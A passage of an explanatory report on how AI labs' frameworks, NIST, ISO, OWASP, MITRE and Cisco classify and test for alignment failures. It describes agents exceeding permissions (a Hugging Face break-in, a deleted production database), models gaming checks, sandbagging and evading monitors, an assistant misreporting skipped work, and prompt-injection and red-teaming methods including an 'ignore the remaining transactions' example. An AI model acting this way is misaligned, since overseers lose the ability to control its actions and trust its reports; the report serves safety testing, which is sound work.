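The framework also covers alignment failures under cybersecurity. A model that can hack might break out of its test environment or disable monitoring, so a High cybersecurity rating requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that no other category triggers such safeguards. A High rating for AI self-improvement requires only security controls, even though the framework gives human control of AI systems as a reason for tracking that category.

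### OpenAI's second list

In May 2026 OpenAI published another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, this time to meet legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) explains that the older framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the new one applies the relevant parts to specific regulations. The new framework has the same four categories as the EU's Code of Practice, including loss of control. Its definition of loss of control combines the EU's wording with parts of California's definition of catastrophic risk.

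So loss of control is a full category in this list. The framework divides it into three tiers:

- In tier 1, a model can complete complex tasks but deceives only in narrow situations where testers strongly prompt it to.
- In tier 2, it works roughly as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several methods of detection. For example, it can hide flaws in software that survive expert review.
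- In tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading control.

OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. The tiers rank a model mostly by how well it could deceive people and less by how often it does, which leaves a gap. Suppose an assistant regularly exaggerates its work, but anyone could catch it by opening the log. It doesn't fit tier 1, because nobody prompted it to deceive, or tier 2, because it is bad at hiding its deception.

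Both of OpenAI's frameworks cover planting a hidden flaw in code. The 2025 document places it in a Research Category, at least when the code is a safeguard, and the 2026 document lists it as an example of tier 2 loss of control. A tester would need to read both to know what OpenAI plans to do about it.

### How events overtook OpenAI's list

The 2025 framework specified no safeguards for a model at the Critical level, but it committed OpenAI to halting development until it had worked some out. In August 2026, early evidence suggested that a model called Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's agents had also recently broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company said it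 would now require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and needed an approach beyond its current framework.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies two ways such a model could cause severe harm. Criminals could use it to attack well-protected systems, or the model could take harmful actions nobody had authorised. OpenAI decided it needed safeguards against both, during development as well as after release.

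Its testers based one evaluation on the Hugging Face incident. They added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to the hardest tasks from the hacking test involved in that incident. A model that attacked a honeypot was trying to cheat instead of solving its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked honeypots in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

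This is a striking improvement, but the test closely resembles a failure OpenAI already knew about, and OpenAI had paid special attention to whether Astra respected security restrictions. The result is good evidence that Astra is less likely to cheat in this way, and weaker evidence about forms of sabotage that the test didn't imitate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and could sometimes evade them on sabotage tasks too. These tests measured what Astra could do when instructed. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

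The same overview describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, so by September 2026 OpenAI was making decisions based on behaviour that its 2025 list mostly assigned to research. It has continued to do so through separate documents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out that month with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included alignment testing among the steps for internal deployment. OpenAI has promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together. Until it does, anyone who relies on the three Tracked Categories will underestimate how much the company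 tests for alignment failures.

### Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its version of July 2026, gives misalignment a threshold of its own. There are four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings"
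- automating research and development in important fields, including AI itself.

A system reaches the misalignment threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can pursue goals on its own and act covertly at least moderately well. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

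This threshold depends partly on where a model is used. The same model could cross it in Anthropic's own research department but not in a bank. A red team therefore has to know what access the model has before designing a realistic test.

Anthropic arrived at this approach gradually. An earlier version of its policy required it to make a case about misalignment only once a model passed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed that threshold, but found it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that it had. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model passed the threshold. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. GovAI's summary, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, says the new version committed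 Anthropic to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring once what GovAI calls the high-stakes sabotage threshold was crossed.

The July version still relies largely on disclosure. When a system reaches the misalignment threshold, Anthropic will disclose the system's capabilities and propensities, its own monitoring practices and the overall level of risk. The policy also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, which is that developers should make a strong argument that their systems won't commit sabotage of this kind. The argument might combine limits on what models can access, monitoring, tests showing that models can't carry out sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive people. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, and notes that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

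Its reason for not committing alone is that the risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is a reasonable concern about pausing, but a less convincing reason not to promise a particular test, since a company can look for sabotage in its own models whatever its competitors do.

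The commitments are more concrete at the threshold for automated research. A model would reach this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. At that point, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by employees and models. It also plans to assess its models' behaviour and tendencies systematically, with red teams checking whether its auditing methods work. Anthropic may well start some of this work earlier, but it isn't required to do so before a model reaches the threshold.

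### What triggers action

These documents give similar failures quite different consequences.

| Framework | Severe risks it covers | Where alignment failures appear | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Mostly in Research Categories | Study, with safeguards required mainly for models that are good at hacking |
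| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Under loss of control | Assessment against tiers that are mostly exploratory |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems, automated research | In a threshold of their own and under automated research | Public reporting, then closer monitoring and alignment assessments |

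Other developers' frameworks had similar weaknesses in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 companies' frameworks and found that they tended to focus on predefined categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. For loss of control, companies typically described open research questions instead of specific precautions. Most made almost no commitment to look for risks they hadn't already identified.

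The frameworks also differ in how much harm counts as severe. Suppose a model sabotaged a hospital's software and 60 patients died. This would exceed the figure of 50 deaths used in both OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and California's law, but fall well short of the thousands of deaths or serious injuries in the Preparedness Framework. It would fall even further short of Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on social impacts for concerns outside that range, and covers legal definitions in separate documents. But a usage policy could help in the hospital case only if a person had told the model to sabotage the software.

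## What do standards bodies ask organisations to test?

A standard is a document in which experts agree on how to do something, such as test a bicycle helmet or manage the risks of software. It carries no penalties of its own, unlike a law, which can impose fines, or an acceptable-use policy, which lets a company close a customer's account. A standard gains force when laws, buyers or insurers refer to it. For example, a bank might buy AI assistants only from suppliers certified to a particular standard.

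Many AI standards describe a process, such as how to identify risks and who must approve a product, and let each organisation decide which risks matter. Others list risks or attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that consults outside experts and the public, publishes both kinds. Its main lists have no category for a model that deceives or resists its operators, though its October 2026 guidance on incidents comes close to including one.

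### NIST's twelve risks

NIST released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" means working out what could go wrong with a particular system in its setting. In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile, or AI 600-1 (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, 2024). The profile defines 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests a way to group them.

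| Risk | What it covers | Suggested group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | Confident but false content that may mislead users | Malfunction |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, advice on self-harm or crime | Malfunction |
| Data privacy | Leaking or inferring personal information | All three |
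| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions | Societal |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups, overly uniform output | Malfunction |
| Human-AI configuration | Trusting AI too much or too little, emotional attachment | Misuse |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation | Misuse |
| Information security | Help with cyberattacks, and attacks on the AI system | Misuse |
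| Intellectual property | Copying protected work, exposing trade secrets | Societal |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Poorly checked data, models or software from suppliers | Malfunction |

The malfunction group shows that NIST didn't limit itself to hostile users. The bank's assistant that misreported its fraud checks fits fairly well under confabulation, but NIST explains confabulation as a natural result of how language models predict the next word. A tester who starts from that explanation will probably ask factual questions and mark the answers, which wouldn't reveal that the assistant had left 150 transactions unopened.

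Sabotage and power-seeking fit less well, because a model can plant a flaw in a monitoring program or give itself administrator rights without stating anything false.

### What NIST removed from its draft

The April 2024 draft came closer to naming alignment failures. Its definition of human-AI configuration, which the National Law Review reproduced, included misalignment of goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems".

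The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of highly capable AI, asked for a separate misalignment category in its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024). The category would include deception, power-seeking and hiding one's intentions or actions, which MIRI argued can arise without any human interaction and need their own tests. MIRI wanted red teams to test a powerful system as if it were working against its safeguards, and to check whether it could evade or manipulate evaluations. It also warned against assuming that a risk is small because it is hard to measure.

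NIST didn't add the category, and its final definition of human-AI configuration no longer mentions misalignment or deceptive behaviour. This may be because the profile covers only risks that already had empirical support in 2024 and leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. That limit is reasonable for a document that any company might use, and MIRI accepted that the systems of the time lacked many of the abilities that would make misalignment dangerous. But MIRI also gave an example from existing models, sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The evidence has grown since then, most visibly when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. NIST said in 2024 that future revisions would add risks as evidence emerged.

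In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST (2026) still listed the framework among its work on AI and cybersecurity in workshop slides from January 2026. Deleting those references would not add deception or sabotage to the framework.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

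NIST's other main list is a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report numbered AI 100-2, classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI they describe four goals:

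- making the system unavailable to other users
- making it produce what the attacker wants instead of what its operator intended
- extracting private information
- getting around restrictions on misuse.

Each attack has an identifier, so two testers can be sure they mean the same one. One entry, NISTAML.027 ("Misaligned Outputs"), covers output that an attacker has manipulated for their own purposes. An attacker can do this through indirect prompt injection, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that a chatbot will read. The report explicitly excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy.

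Suppose a fraudster typed "ignore the remaining transactions" into the reference field of a payment, and the bank's assistant skipped them. A tester could classify this as indirect prompt injection and find published methods for testing it. AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks that Vassilev and colleagues recommend, measures whether data from outside tools can hijack an agent. If the assistant skipped the same transactions with no fraudster involved, the failure would be outside the taxonomy, even though the bank would be just as exposed.

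The exclusion makes sense for a report about attacks, and some of the recommended defences would help with or without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating models as untrusted components and designing systems to assume that a model exposed to attackers will produce malicious output. If the bank gave its assistant read-only access, neither a fraudster nor the assistant's own faulty behaviour could cause it to alter a payment record, but it could still give a false report.

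NIST published a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. A NIST bulletin (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agents and mentions a new index of these attacks. The draft's abstract is still organised around attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its wording is almost the same as in 2025, except that "SI", for super intelligence, has replaced "AI", and NIST seems to use the new term for AI systems in general.

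NIST's early testing guidance for developers also focused on deliberate misuse. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden called for guidelines to help developers carry out red teaming. NIST cited this instruction in its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which it announced as advice on protecting models from people who want to cause harm.

### Agents that act without instructions

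NIST's recent work on agents has a wider scope. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helps organise tests of commercial AI systems and research on securing them. By October 2026 NIST had a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the same centre under a new name. That month the centre published guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

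The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those safeguards must be ones that limit the agent's task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. The definition covers much of what this reference calls sabotage and power-seeking, such as an agent that disables its monitor or takes access it wasn't given.

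Investigators can apply this definition by checking records of what the agent did and what instructions it received. They don't have to judge the agent's aims, as they would with the term "alignment failure".

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) presents ten voluntary practices as advice on handling "rogue" agents. The practices cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, and verifying that an agent is contained before restarting it. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may use them too.

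A red team could turn the practices into tests, for instance by having an agent try to switch off its monitor and checking whether anyone notices. But the guidance follows the stages of managing an incident and doesn't replace a taxonomy of behaviours to look for. It is also unclear whether the bank's assistant would qualify. Nobody told it to skip 150 transactions, and its false report made the work harder to oversee, but it didn't break through any control.

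NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the report from a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources for model developers. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), also from NIST, belongs to a series on how to identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. Those controls matter when testing for power-seeking, because a tester can't show that an agent exceeded its permissions unless someone has defined them.

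### The international standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. Huwyler (2025) notes in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* that clause 6.1 requires organisations to assess the risks of their AI systems but lets them choose the method.

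ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. Its annexes give examples of objectives, such as fairness and security, and of sources of risk, such as the level of automation and hardware faults. These examples are prompts for discussion, and an organisation may add to them or ignore them. A company that considers the level of automation might well ask what happens when an agent misreports its work, but the standard doesn't require it to.

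A third group of documents, the ISO/IEC 42119 series, covers AI testing. One part, still in development in 2025, is about red teaming. It could fill a gap, because an organisation can meet ISO/IEC 42001 with a careful risk process and still know little about how to run a good red-team exercise.

### The European standards

European standards are more closely tied to law. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The company may use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough. Two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing harmonised standards.

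The Commission originally wanted the standards by spring 2025, but the committees missed that date. A draft standard on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025. The Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems partly because of the delays. Until the standards are ready, companies are less certain which tests will satisfy a regulator.

The work mainly concerns high-risk uses and covers subjects including risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A good record-keeping standard could help testers catch an assistant that misreports its work, even if the standard didn't mention deception. But the bank would probably not have to follow it, because the Act has an exemption for fraud detection. For the most capable general-purpose models, companies can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists, so the Code's list of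 propensities remains the most detailed official guide for testers.

### Do process standards avoid blind spots?

A process standard has no fixed list of risks, so in principle it can't leave one out. The bank's staff know how their fraud checks work. If they went through each step and asked what could go wrong, they might realise that the assistant could skip transactions, and suggest checking its log, even if no committee had anticipated the problem. Regular reviews can also pick up new problems, while the definitions in NIST's profile date from 2024.

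A process for identifying risks catches a failure only if somebody thinks of it. People who have never seen an AI system deceive its operators may not think of that, so it is natural for them to start from a published list. NIST also moved towards a list. Its framework described a process in January 2023, and by July 2024 NIST had added a list of 12 generative AI risks, although a presidential order had called for the addition.

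Kennedy and colleagues list the AI Risk Management Framework, the Generative AI Profile, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, among the best-known taxonomies that red teams use. Their exercise at a security conference tested office software that used generative AI, partly to try out the Generative AI Profile. The exercise's six risk categories probably came from the profile, which lists 12 risks. If so, the exercise left out half of them. Kennedy and colleagues also repeat a common criticism that popular lists are too general to use without adapting them to the setting.

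Huwyler offers another list for organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001. It groups 53 specific threats into nine domains, including misuse, bias, poisoned training data and unreliable outputs. None of the 53 is a model that deceives its operators, sabotages its work or seeks power. For the bank's assistant, the closest threats are factual hallucination and incorrect summarisation. Huwyler still recommends that auditors use the taxonomy as a definitive checklist for completeness, and that red teams use it to set the scope of their tests.

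To test the taxonomy, Huwyler sorted 133 incidents that a public database recorded between May and November 2025. Every incident fitted a category, with 61 per cent under misuse and 27 per cent under unreliable outputs. This is limited evidence that the taxonomy is complete, because almost any incident can fit a broad category. For example, an incident in which an agent deliberately wrote faulty code could be classed under unreliable outputs, and the taxonomy would still appear to cover everything. The database also includes only incidents that people noticed and reported, as Huwyler acknowledges when explaining the low counts for bias.

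The taxonomy links each domain to an organisation's losses, such as legal costs or damage to its reputation. This helps a company decide how much money to set aside, but a model that deceives its developer without causing a loss would get little weight.

Neither source surveyed organisations certified under ISO/IEC 42001, so it is unknown how many of them import a list of things to test, or from where. The benefit would depend heavily on which list they chose. The Generative AI Profile would at least lead them to test for false statements. According to Huwyler, MITRE ATLAS concentrates on malicious intent and largely excludes failures that don't involve an attacker. A company that combined the two would have a long list, but would still have to add sabotage to it.

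## What does the security community look for?

Security lists typically assume that an attacker exploits a weakness. The assumption comes from defending computer networks, where a weakness does no harm until someone exploits it. It gives testers the clear job of playing the attacker. But lists based on it cover few failures that no attacker caused, such as the false report by the bank's assistant.

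Lists written for AI agents have started to relax this assumption. By late 2026, two of them had categories for agents that go wrong without an attacker, but neither had a separate category for a model that deceives its operators.

### Attackers' tactics in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It follows the method of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how hackers break into computers, which organises attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

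In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) call ATLAS one of the most comprehensive catalogues of its kind. They also note that it relies on documented attacks instead of trying to anticipate new ones, and find gaps in its coverage of harmful content and of agents that work together. Cisco was introducing its own list at the time, so it had an interest in finding gaps. Relying on documented attacks also means testers know they aren't spending time on purely imaginary ones.

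Like NIST's taxonomy of attacks, ATLAS has no entry for cases where the bank's assistant skips transactions without a fraudster causing it to. Huwyler argues that the failures ATLAS largely excludes, such as unintended behaviour and data drift (a model becoming less accurate as the world changes), often carry higher operational risks.

### OWASP's list for language models

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation known for its short lists of software risks. It first published its Top 10 for applications built on large language models in 2023. The 2025 edition begins with prompt injection, the use of crafted text to change what a model does. Most of the other entries describe something an attacker could exploit, steal or corrupt, though misinformation and excessive agency don't depend on an attacker.

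OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The definition therefore covers damage caused by a harmless prompt that the model handled badly, as well as damage caused by an attacker's malicious email.

The weakness lies in what developers let the model do. OWASP gives three root causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. In its example, an assistant that summarises emails only needs to read them, but its plug-in can also send them. An attacker's email tricks the model into forwarding sensitive information. The developers could have prevented this by choosing a plug-in that can only read mail, granting read-only access to the account, or requiring the user to press "send".

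None of these remedies requires anyone to know why the model misbehaved, which is a strength because an AI system's goals are hard to establish. But a tester who follows the definition will mainly check whether an agent could do damage, and may learn little about whether it tends to. An agent can also fail while using only the permissions it needs, as the bank's assistant did. OWASP recommends logging what agents do, but only as a way to limit damage, whereas the bank's log might be the only evidence that anything went wrong.

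OWASP replaced this edition in August 2026. The new one kept all ten categories and reordered eight, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Citadelo, a security-testing firm, explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the ranking now draws on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Incident data counts for 25 per cent of the ranking, and the community's vote still counts for most of it.

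Prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten if the ranking had used incident counts alone. Experts kept it in first place, and OWASP attributes the low count to the effort companies put into preventing it. Incident data is hard to interpret because a risk can look small when people are defending against it. Cases where an assistant quietly skips work probably won't appear in a vulnerability database, because few people would report them as security flaws.

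The new edition does contain advice that would help the bank. In its entry on misinformation, which rose from ninth to seventh, OWASP recommends verifying a model's claims before acting on them. The bank could have a separate program compare the assistant's report with the log before releasing any payments. The list's founder, Steve Wilson, also advises security teams to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" in the announcement of the new list (OWASP, 2026), and this advice applies to the bank's assistant even if nobody fooled it.

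### OWASP's list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, which are software built around AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) explains that the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to go deeper into the security of agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) briefly defines each risk from a release candidate of the list. The table's last column shows whether each definition and its explanation require an outsider.

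| Risk | What goes wrong | Is an outsider required? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Planted instructions change the agent's goal | Yes |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | Usually |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits more authority than it should have | Usually |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent relies on a poisoned or fake component | Yes |
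| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Usually |
| Memory and context poisoning | Someone plants false information in the agent's memory | Yes |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Yes |
| Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | No |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent | Yes |
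| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and becomes an insider threat | Not necessarily |

Human-agent trust exploitation is close to the bank's problem. In Sotiropoulos's example, an AI assistant tells a finance worker that a payment to a supplier is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. The worker approves the payment, which is fraudulent. The bank's staff would be misled in much the same way. But a poisoned memory entry had influenced the assistant's verification, and the definition begins with attackers who exploit people's trust, so a tester would look for a way to corrupt the assistant. The test may miss an assistant that misreports its work without having been corrupted.

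Cascading failures can begin by accident. For example, one agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting the network down. The first agent may have hallucinated the attack or received a false alert that someone planted.

Rogue agents are the closest match to alignment failures, but OWASP's wording varies. The short definition begins "Compromised or malicious agents deviate from intended goals" and gives no source for the malice. A later slide in the same presentation describes an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised", possibly through gradual changes in its behaviour. Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate the category with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and give the example of a coding agent on Replit that deleted a production database. Under most of these descriptions, an agent can become rogue without an outsider's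 involvement.

Companies that explain the list to customers interpret it similarly. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* says an outside compromise "can initiate" the problem, but the category concerns how the agent behaves afterwards. It lists scheming (appearing compliant while pursuing hidden objectives), reward hacking and self-replication among the common patterns. In one scenario, an agent assigned to cut costs deletes the company's backups because this saves the most money.

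So deception, sabotage and some kinds of power-seeking can all fall under a single entry. This is better than having no entry for them, but a red team that says "we tested for rogue agents" could have tested for only one of these. A useful report would have to say which behaviours the team tested for and in what situations.

### An agent that never exceeds its permissions

Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from a software security company, shows why this kind of failure is hard to detect. A fictional agent called Indexer maintains a company's search index. It reads what looks like an internal memo suggesting that the documents people open most often are the most valuable. Indexer starts to rank security notices low because few people read them. It also follows links to files that its permissions let it open but that are outside its approved collections. Other agents come to depend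 on the index, and a compliance review misses a known security flaw.

Investigators find no malicious code and no policy violation. Snyk distinguishes between what an agent may do and which people and systems depend on its output. Most security tools monitor what the agent may do, but in this story only the people and systems depending on its output changed.

Even here, the trouble starts with a poisoned document, so an outsider may have caused it. But Snyk's suggested precautions include regularly checking that people can still find important documents through the index, and this check works whatever the cause. A bank could similarly plant a few known cases of fraud among the 200 transactions. If the assistant opened only 50, it would probably miss some of the planted cases.

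### Microsoft's list and the overlap between authors

Microsoft's taxonomy of ways agents fail refers to an earlier OWASP document on threats to agents, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues. Two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's agentic list, as did Apostol Vassilev, the first author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, and Hyrum Anderson of Cisco.

This overlap probably helps keep the terminology consistent. But if the same risk appears on both Microsoft's list and OWASP's, that is weaker evidence of its importance than if two separate groups had identified it independently. Likewise, a risk's absence from both lists is weaker evidence that it is unimportant.

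### OWASP's red-teaming manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, gives testers a method with eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, described the phases when the draft went out for public comment in July:

1. **Planning:** The team agrees on its objectives and on what testers may and may not do.
2. **Reconnaissance:** Testers gather information about the system. For example, the way it refuses unsafe requests may reveal which model it uses.
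3. **Attack surface mapping:** They chart every point where someone could reach or influence the system, then compare the chart with known threat taxonomies to produce a test plan.
4. **Exploitation:** They carry out attacks, such as prompt injection, data poisoning and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.
5. **Persistence:** They check whether an attack can outlast a single chat, for example by corrupting an agent's memory, and whether it can push the system into restricted actions.
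6. **Impact assessment:** They work out what data the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread.
7. **Reporting:** They score the results in a way that others can reproduce, using measures such as the share of attacks that succeeded.
8. **Remediation:** They pair each successful attack with a way to detect it, and add the attack to the tests that run whenever the software changes.

The test targets therefore come largely from the third phase, which combines a map of the system with existing lists. NeuralTrust says the manual ties its method to the two OWASP lists, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. If a failure is missing from all of these, testers have to think of it themselves. Rogue agents are on the agentic list, so they could be included in the plan, and Sotiropoulos recommends regular red teaming for rogue behaviour.

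But the later phases suit attacks better. An attack success rate can't measure how often an agent misbehaves when nobody attacks it. A tester would have to give the agent ordinary work, perhaps for hours, and count the failures. The manual seems to allow this, since its scope includes safety and robustness as well as security, but testers would need to adapt the method.

Other security guidance has a similar emphasis. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* has testers identify threats, including the people or groups behind them, before designing attack scenarios. According to Real Python, security teams also use the OWASP Top 10 for language models as a checklist for red-team coverage. A team that does so can cover all ten items without ever giving an agent an ordinary task and checking its report on the work.

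### How Cisco redrew its list

Cisco, a maker of networking equipment and security software, published the first version of its AI framework in December 2025. Chang and colleagues describe its hierarchy of 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, along with 25 kinds of harmful content. They define objectives as attackers' goals. For example, an attacker whose objective is "goal hijacking" might use the technique of "direct prompt injection".

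Some names in this version sound like alignment failures but mean something else. "Sabotage" covered attacks on an AI system, such as corrupting its memory or data. A "rogue agent" was something introduced into a system as part of an attack on its communications. "Deception" appeared alongside scams as a type of harmful content. A tester who searched the list for these words could easily conclude that it covered models that sabotage or deceive.

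Chang and colleagues call their taxonomy, Cisco's framework, the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date. They compared it with ATLAS, OWASP's lists, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and industry guidelines on seven points, including content safety, supply chains and systems with several agents. Cisco's framework got a "yes" on all seven. But the seven points didn't include failures without an attacker, so the comparison couldn't reveal the framework's gap in that area.

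The security company Trend Micro had already identified this gap in 2024. It warned that rogue AI could accidentally cause harm "with no attacker present", and argued that the security community's work on these threats needed to consider causes as well as attacks.

Cisco revised its list in September 2026. One of the two main changes described in its *Evolving With Agentic Risk* was to merge jailbreaks into goal hijacking, because the same trick can often serve both purposes. Cisco expects that five researchers would disagree about how to classify the hardest cases. Software that has to separate such similar categories becomes less reliable at detecting either. More detailed entries still record where the harmful input came from.

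The larger change was a new objective, "Agentic Autonomy Failures", for agents that go off course without an identifiable outside instruction. It has eight subtechniques under three techniques:

- **Excessive agency:** The agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval or by using a tool or permission outside its task.
- **Goal drift:** The agent adds unauthorised work, replaces its goal or gradually abandons its limits.
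- **Reward hacking:** The agent works towards the appearance of success, for example by gaming a metric or getting around a check on its work.

An "objective" in Cisco's taxonomy no longer has to be an attacker's goal. Cisco classifies the 2025 deletion of a database as excessive agency, and the 2026 Hugging Face break-in as both reward hacking and excessive agency.

Cisco and OWASP now use "excessive agency" to mean different things. OWASP's 2025 definition applies when developers have given a system more power than it needs, and Cisco's applies when an agent goes beyond the power it was given. An agent with very broad permissions could therefore meet OWASP's definition without doing anything wrong. An agent with narrow permissions could still meet Cisco's if it found a way around them.

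The new objective, "Agentic Autonomy Failures", is numbered OB-002, which meant "Jailbreak" in the first version. A company comparing test results from before and after September 2026 could mistake a change in the list for a change in its agents.

### Why it matters whether an agent was pushed

Under Cisco's rules, a new direction from a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document counts as goal hijacking. An agent adopting a materially different goal without any such direction counts as goal drift. Cisco separates the two because they need different defences.

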